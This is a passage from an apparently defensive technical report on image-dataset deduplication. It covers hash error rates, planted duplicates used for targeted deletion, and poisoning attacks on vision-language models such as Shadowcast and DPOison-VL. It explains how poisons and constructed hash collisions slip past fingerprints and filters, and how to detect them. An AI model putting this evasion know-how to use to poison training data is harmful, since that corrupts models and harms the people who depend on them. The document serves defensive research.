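Debenedetti and colleagues recommend deduplication despite their own attack, because they judge the privacy risk from memorised duplicates to be far worse than the one they discovered. Differential privacy doesn't remove the need for deduplication, because its protection weakens exponentially with the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) makes the same point about near-duplicates, whose combined influence can be large even when training limits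 the influence of each record.

Deduplication reduces memorisation without eliminating it. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) compared language models trained on the original and deduplicated versions of one text collection. Deduplication lowered the share of training text an attacker could extract, but an attacker with several kinds of access could still extract a substantial amount.

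Deduplication is still advisable despite the risk of targeted deletion. Skipping it would keep every planted copy along with the target, and the copies would still outnumber it. Choosing a better rule for which image to keep has much smaller drawbacks.

### Later work on inserted duplicates

The closest later study concerns machine unlearning rather than deduplication. In unlearning, a model's owner removes the influence of certain records after training, usually because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who inserts duplicates of other people's records and then asks the owner to unlearn them. In some settings, unlearning the duplicates seriously damaged the model. In others, the model retained the records' influence because the originals were still in the training set, so the attacker could accuse the owner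 of not complying.

That attack works only if its duplicates survive deduplication, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to make pictures whose features stayed close to the originals' while their pixels differed as much as possible. An attacker who wants deduplication to delete the target instead needs a picture that the builder's program will match to the target.

*Curation Leaks* (2026) studies privacy attacks that infer which pictures were in the target dataset used to guide data selection. When the selection was based on images, removing the most exposed pictures made more than 80% of the target pictures more vulnerable, so such removal is not a dependable remedy for this kind of leak.

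No one has tested targeted deletion through deduplication, so the survival odds above are predictions. They should be reliable for a simple keep rule and plain copies. It is much less certain that an attacker could link distinct pictures through a single insert, or that losing a few dozen pictures would noticeably change what a model learns about a subject.

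## Measuring a matching step and adding checks to it

A dataset builder can measure the accuracy of a matching step by judging a sample of picture pairs by eye, including pairs the program did not match. Published error rates are a poor substitute, because the same fingerprinting method can make no false matches on pictures without people but many on faces. Once the builder knows how far to trust the matches, they can use them for more than deleting duplicates. For example, two matched files that look the same but differ in their pixels may be a poisoned image and its clean original.

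### Sampling pairs by distance

A matching program can join two different pictures (a false match) or leave two copies of one picture apart (a missed match). A builder who checks only the pairs below the threshold will never see a missed match, so the sample has to cover both sides:

1. Find each picture's nearest neighbour, the other picture with the closest fingerprint, and record the distance.
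2. Sort these pairs into bands by distance and draw a random sample from each band.
3. Have two people label every sampled pair as copies or different pictures, without seeing the distance.
4. Multiply the share of true copies in each sample by the number of pairs in that band.
5. Repeat for each kind of picture in the dataset, such as faces, documents and product photos.

The table gives invented results for a million photos and a 64-bit pHash.

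| Distance in bits | Pairs in the band | Pairs checked | True copies found | Estimated true copies in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 200 | 196 | 39,200 |
| 2–6 | 20,000 | 200 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 8–12 | 100,000 | 400 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 14 or more | 840,000 | 400 | 2 | 4,200 |

With a threshold of 6 bits, the program matches 60,000 pairs, of which about 54,200 are true copies, so about 10% of its matches are false. It misses 14,200 of an estimated 68,400 true copies, or 21%. Adding up the raw counts would give a miss rate of only 11%, which is too low because the sample contains far too few of the distant pairs. The same labels can be used to evaluate other thresholds. At 12 bits, the program would miss only 6% of the copies, but 60% of its matches would be false.

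The last band is the main source of uncertainty. Finding 2 copies among 400 pairs is consistent with about 500 to 15,000 copies in the whole band, so the true share of missed copies could be between 16% and 32%. Any extra labelling time is best spent on pairs from this band.

A medical study is a good model for this procedure. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets for duplicates. Their hash shrinks a scan to 16 × 16 × 16 cells and compares each cell with the median, which gives 4,096 bits. They set the threshold at 100 bits and labelled 5,000 nearest-neighbour pairs by hand. Of the 1,000 pairs below the threshold, 989 were true duplicates, and of the 4,000 above it, 974 were duplicates that the hash had missed.

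The study identified 118,487 duplicate pairs in total, and the hash found 56,051 of them, or 47%. The rest took manual tracing or changes to the method for particular datasets. All of these methods probably missed some duplicates, so 47% is an upper limit on the share the hash found. The sample counts above don't show that the hash found half of all duplicates, because the two samples covered different fractions of their bands.

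Many of the 974 missed pairs were different reconstructions or contrast phases of one scan. Someone keeping test patients out of the training data would call these duplicates, but someone looking for poisoned images made by small pixel changes would not, because each such image is a copy of one particular file. Before labelling starts, the builder has to decide whether such pairs count as duplicates.

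Some practices from other studies make the labels more reliable. In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), which looked for copies between the training and test pictures of CIFAR, the annotator saw each pair beside an image of its pixel-by-pixel difference. The annotator started with the most similar pairs, moved on to less similar ones, and stopped after labelling 20 in a row as different. This stopping rule is weak, because such a run would still occur one time in twenty if 14% of the pairs at that distance were copies. *DIPBox* (2026) describes a stricter protocol for tumour images, in which two people judged each suspected pair and a third settled disagreements.

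Pairs with identical hashes need checking too. Jain and colleagues removed duplicates from a set of ImageNet photos by labelling pairs at increasing hash distances. In one round they inspected 500 pairs at distance 0 and found only one true duplicate, perhaps partly because other hashes had already caught most of the real ones.

The share of true copies also varies with the source. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 scanned documents and found that 35.2% of the test pages had a near-duplicate among the training pages. A single error rate for a dataset of both photos and documents would not be accurate for either type.

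After deduplication, the builder can sample the remaining images again. *Pixelis* (2026) uses the number of near-duplicates confirmed in a random sample of pairs to estimate how many remain in its dataset. If a sample of 300 pairs contains no near-duplicates, they could still make up about 1% of all pairs. In a large dataset, the sample should consist of nearest-neighbour pairs, because two images picked at random are almost never copies.

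### Adding poisoned copies and constructed collisions

A random sample will probably contain no attacks, so the builder has to make some. The desired result depends on the use.

| Test set | How to make it | Good result in deduplication | Good result in an integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless copies | Compress, resize or crop the builder's own pictures | Match | Match |
| Poisoned copies | Run a published attack such as Shadowcast on them | Match | No match |
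| Poisoned copies that also evade | Make the same attack push the fingerprint away from the original's | Match | No match |
| Constructed collisions | Alter a picture until its fingerprint equals that of a different one | No match | No match |

Three hundred pictures per set are enough for an initial test. One graphics card would need about seven hours to poison a set at Shadowcast's 86 seconds per picture. Random noise of the same size is quicker to make but isn't a substitute, because a real poison's pattern may be coarser.

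The builder should record distances as well as matches, and report the results for each set separately. An average over attacks and ordinary errors would be meaningless, because the attacker decides how common attacks are.

A test is also more realistic when the originals are mixed with many other pictures. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer lightly altered ImageNet's validation pictures, then searched for the originals in a set that also contained the training pictures. The nearest result was the original 61% of the time with a 256-bit pHash and 77–88% of the time with neural-network hashes. Looking at the ten nearest results raised pHash's share by only one percentage point.

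### Error rates on faces and other pictures

The best evidence that error rates depend on the kind of picture comes from Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They ran NeuralHash on six sets of 202,599 pictures each, counting only identical hashes as matches. One set contained no people, and the other five contained the same celebrity faces with different amounts of blur. They also tested PhotoDNA on the set without people and on the unblurred faces.

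| Pictures | Fingerprint | False matches | Known duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | NeuralHash | 0 | Not reported |
| Unblurred faces | NeuralHash | 12 | 64.7% |
| Lightly blurred | NeuralHash | 12 | 65.9% |
| Only the face blurred | NeuralHash | 6 | 77.3% |
| Moderately blurred | NeuralHash | 126 | 57.9% |
| Heavily blurred | NeuralHash | 270 | 47.3% |
| Unblurred faces | PhotoDNA, L2 threshold 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
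| Unblurred faces | PhotoDNA, L2 threshold 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

PhotoDNA also made no false matches on the pictures without people.

The shares of missed duplicates are based on at least 4,629 pictures of faces that the researchers judged identical or very similar to another picture. (NeuralHash correctly matched 1,559 of them, which would give a miss rate of 66.3% rather than 64.7%, so the published rate may use a slightly different total.) These shares probably overstate the problem for a dataset builder, because some of the 4,629 are separate photos of one person in almost the same pose rather than edited copies. A threshold above 0 would also let NeuralHash find more of the 4,629, but it would produce more false matches.

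Faces cause trouble because they resemble one another, so many of their hash bits come out the same. If a bit is 1 in a share $p$ of pictures, two unrelated pictures agree on it with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The probability that two randomly chosen pictures have the same value for a bit is 0.5 if the bit is evenly split and 0.68 if it is 1 in 80% of pictures. On pictures without people, each of NeuralHash's 96 bits was 1 in between 35% and 65% of pictures. On unblurred faces, 30 bits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred faces, 61 did.

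If the bits were uneven but independent, the first false match would be expected at around 12 trillion faces. It came after about 70,000 because the bits also depend on one another. To check both properties, a builder can hash a few thousand pictures of each kind and count how often each bit is 1 and how often each pair of bits is equal. This requires no labelling.

The 12 false matches can be scaled up to a larger dataset. A set of 202,599 pictures contains about 20.5 billion pairs, and 10 million pictures contain about 50 trillion, so the expected number of false matches is

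$$\frac{12}{20.5\ \text{billion}} \times 50\ \text{trillion} \approx 29{,}000$$

This assumes that the same rate applies because the 10 million pictures are also mostly frontal, well-lit faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's own model predicts that 0.55% of 10 million pictures, or 55,000, would share a hash with a different picture, which is nearly the same result. With only 12 events, the plausible range is about 15,000 to 51,000 pairs.

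For general web pictures, the number should be much smaller. The two false matches Dwyer found in ImageNet would scale to about 100 in 10 million. For faces, PhotoDNA's 32 false matches at the looser threshold would scale to 78,000. Its single match at the stricter threshold is too little to extrapolate from.

In deduplication, 29,000 false matches would remove at most 0.3% of the faces, which few builders would notice. The same errors matter more if the program copies captions between matched pictures, because it would then label one person's face with another person's name.

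### Hardening the fingerprint

Randomising the input is one of several defences that make a fingerprint harder to evade. The program adds random noise to both pictures, compares their fingerprints, repeats this many times and uses the majority result. An attacker who has changed a picture just enough to avoid a match gains little, because most of the noisy versions still match.

*Double Down on Defense* introduces DualShield, a system that combines this voting with a change to the picture. Before publishing a picture, its owner alters it by up to 16 grey levels in a pattern that moves it away from the matching boundary. Anyone who later copies the picture starts from this more robust version.

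The voting also allows a guarantee, called certified matching. If the noisy comparisons produce a match with probability at least $p$, no change to the query picture smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the majority. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the L2 distance between the pictures before and after it.

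DualShield uses $\sigma = 0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and runs 5,000 comparisons. Even if all 5,000 agree, they establish with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9986, which gives a radius of 0.2993. Seven of the eight fingerprints tested had exactly this average radius and the eighth came close, so the result mostly reflects the number of comparisons. Running twenty times as many would raise the radius to only about 0.38.

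To compare this radius with a poison, both have to use the same brightness scale and picture size. The tests used 512 × 512 colour pictures, which have 786,432 values between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 8 grey levels, the cap in Shadowcast, has a size of

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{786{,}432} \approx 27.8$$

| Change to a 512 × 512 colour picture | L2 size | Typical change per value, in grey levels |
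|---|---|---|
| Largest change the guarantee covers | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Every value changed by 1 level | 3.5 | 1 |
| A DPOison-VL poison, scaled to this size | About 17 | 4.8 |
| Every value changed by 8 levels | 27.8 | 8 |
| Weakest attack tested on DualShield | 40 | 11.5 |
| Strongest attack tested on DualShield | 180 | 52 |

A typical poison is therefore more than 50 times too large for the guarantee to cover. On a 336 × 336 picture, the full 8-level change would have a size of 18.3, which is still far outside the guarantee.

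The experimental results are more encouraging than the guarantee. Attackers who knew the unprotected fingerprints evaded them 98.6% of the time, averaged over three attack strengths. Voting alone reduced this to 43.8%, and voting with altered originals reduced it to 11.8%. Against the weakest attack, which is stronger than a typical poison, the full system failed in 0.09% of cases.

A dataset builder can rarely use the full system, because other people published the pictures. Voting alone is possible but slow. A certified decision takes 5,100 comparisons, which require 10,200 fingerprints. At the 123 pictures a second that Mendez and colleagues measured for SSCD, each pair would take 83 seconds. Voting might suit a few disputed matches, but certifying *MONET*'s 7.5 billion candidate pairs at that speed would take about 20,000 years.

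The protection can also make ordinary matching worse. With DualShield, the share of harmlessly edited copies that SSCD missed rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. The test for false matches found none, but it used only 2,000 unrelated pairs per fingerprint, so the true rate is probably below 0.15%. A rate of 0.15% would still give a picture 150,000 false matches in a dataset of 100 million.

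CertPHash gets its guarantee by training a new hash network designed to provide it. In the same tests, one CertPHash model matched about 6% of unrelated pairs, and the other matched all of them. A hash that matches every pair can't be evaded, but it is useless for finding copies, so robustness figures are of little use without a false-match rate.

A third proposal is to add ordinary cryptography, as Bhatia and Meng suggested for NeuralHash. If a program passes each perceptual hash through SHA-256, for example, an outsider can no longer see whether a change to a picture has brought two hashes closer together. But the program can then match only identical perceptual hashes, and NeuralHash missed 64.7% of duplicate faces when matches had to be identical. The fix also doesn't separate two pictures that already share a hash, or stop an attacker who has a copy of the network.

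All of this hardening protects against evasion, not poisoning. A more robust hash matches a subtly poisoned image to its clean original more reliably. This helps deduplication, because the two files are grouped together and the keep rule can be applied to them. It also helps a blocklist recognise altered copies of known poisons. But it weakens an integrity check, because if no small change can break the match, a small enough poison is guaranteed to pass.

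### Using a match to find and undo changes

A match is useful mainly because it gives the builder two versions of one picture to compare, and deleting the matched image loses that opportunity. The following checks compare the two versions.

| Check | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the pixels of matched files | Opening both files at full size | Separates lookalikes in medical images; apparently untested on poisons |
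| Prefer the copy with a known source | Keeping a list of trusted sources | Reasoning only |
| Replace the doubtful file with the trusted one | Storage, and permission to use the trusted file | Indirect, from experiments with random noise |
| Confirm with an unrelated fingerprint | One more fingerprint for each matched picture, and some lost copies | Collisions rarely transfer between hand-designed and neural hashes |
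| Log every removal | A few gigabytes of storage | Experience with medical datasets |

**Comparing pixels** applies to files whose perceptual hashes match but whose SHA-256 values differ. The result depends on which files are compared and how the images are resized. *ReuScope* (2026) compared frames from videos taken by a swallowed camera, and 1,381 of 11,581 validation frames had the same pHash as a training frame. It scored these matches by normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 when two pictures are identical apart from overall brightness and contrast. With one training frame per validation frame, 540 pairs scored at least 0.99. Allowing a validation frame to match any training frame with the same pHash raised the count to 799, while changing the picture size and resizing method lowered the original 540 to 387. A builder therefore has to compare all the members of a group and fix the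 settings in advance.

A single similarity score is too coarse for detecting poisons. According to Jian and Yang, the typical change in a DPOison-VL poison is about 4.8 grey levels. A change that size in a photo whose brightness varies by 50 levels leaves the correlation at about 0.995, so the poisoned copy would pass as identical. Shrinking the pictures to 96 × 96 first, as *ReuScope* did, would hide even more of the change.

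A better check is to subtract one full-size picture from the other and examine the difference. Compression errors gather around edges and follow JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks, while a poison can also cover smooth areas such as a plain wall. JPEG files record their compression settings, so a program can compress the trusted file with the suspect file's settings. If the result is nearly identical to the suspect file, compression explains the difference. Otherwise somebody has cropped, sharpened, resized or poisoned the picture, and a person or a second program has to look further. At an assumed 20 pairs a second, one processor core would take about 375 hours to compare the 27 million pictures that matching removed from *MONET* with the copies it kept.

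A difference image doesn't show which file somebody altered, so the builder needs to know where the files came from. The builder should prefer the file from the more trusted source, as in the rule that protects against targeted deletion.

**Replacing the file** means keeping the record and its caption but swapping the doubtful picture for the trusted one. The photo of Biden captioned "Joe Biden" then becomes an ordinary training example. Jian and Yang's experiments indirectly suggest that restoring the original pixels should remove the harm. When they made random changes instead of calculated ones, under the same cap, the attack succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 66.5–98% for the real poisons, so the harm came from the calculated pixels. Replacement also keeps captions that deduplication would discard, though it can't correct a false one.

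Replacing a file after a false match puts the wrong picture under a correct caption. At NeuralHash's error rate on faces, automatic replacement would mislabel thousands of people in a set of 10 million. An attacker could cause the same error on purpose by constructing a collision.

**A second fingerprint** of a different kind, like the one Apple planned, reduces both risks. *Pixelis* instead removes every picture whose pHash is within 8 bits of another's, without checking its embedding. This is faster, but it accepts every constructed pHash collision as a match. A reasonable compromise is to require two matching fingerprints to replace a picture and only one to flag it.

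**A log** should record both files' hashes and sources, the distance between them, the threshold, the rule applied and the file kept. At 200 bytes per entry, 27 million removals would take about 5.4 gigabytes. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the builder can find every picture from it that was kept over a clean copy and reverse the choice. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a standard format, MAP, for recording which datasets a collection contains, how they overlap and how its builders handled duplicates. MAP describes whole datasets, so the builder would still need a separate log of individual pictures.

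### Pictures without a trusted original

Most of these checks need a clean copy to compare with, and many poisoned images won't have one. Jian and Yang tested two defences on DPOison-VL that don't need an original: processing the images before training, which is commonly done by compression, and filtering out examples by their features. They present the tests as a guide for future defences.

JPEG compression or a feature filter may not be enough alone. Shadowcast mostly survived JPEG compression. A feature filter is best suited to attacks that, like Shadowcast, shift a picture's features. DPOison-VL instead chooses pixel changes for their effect on the model's training updates. When Jian and Yang tried the feature-shifting method in preference tuning, it succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, so an effective poison there may lack the features that such a filter looks for.

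The builder can try both defences on the poisoned test set. For Shadowcast's poisons, a quick check is to compress the pictures, recompute their features and measure how far the features have moved back towards those of the originals. For DPOison-VL's poisons, the only reliable check is to train a small model on the processed pictures and see whether the attack still works.
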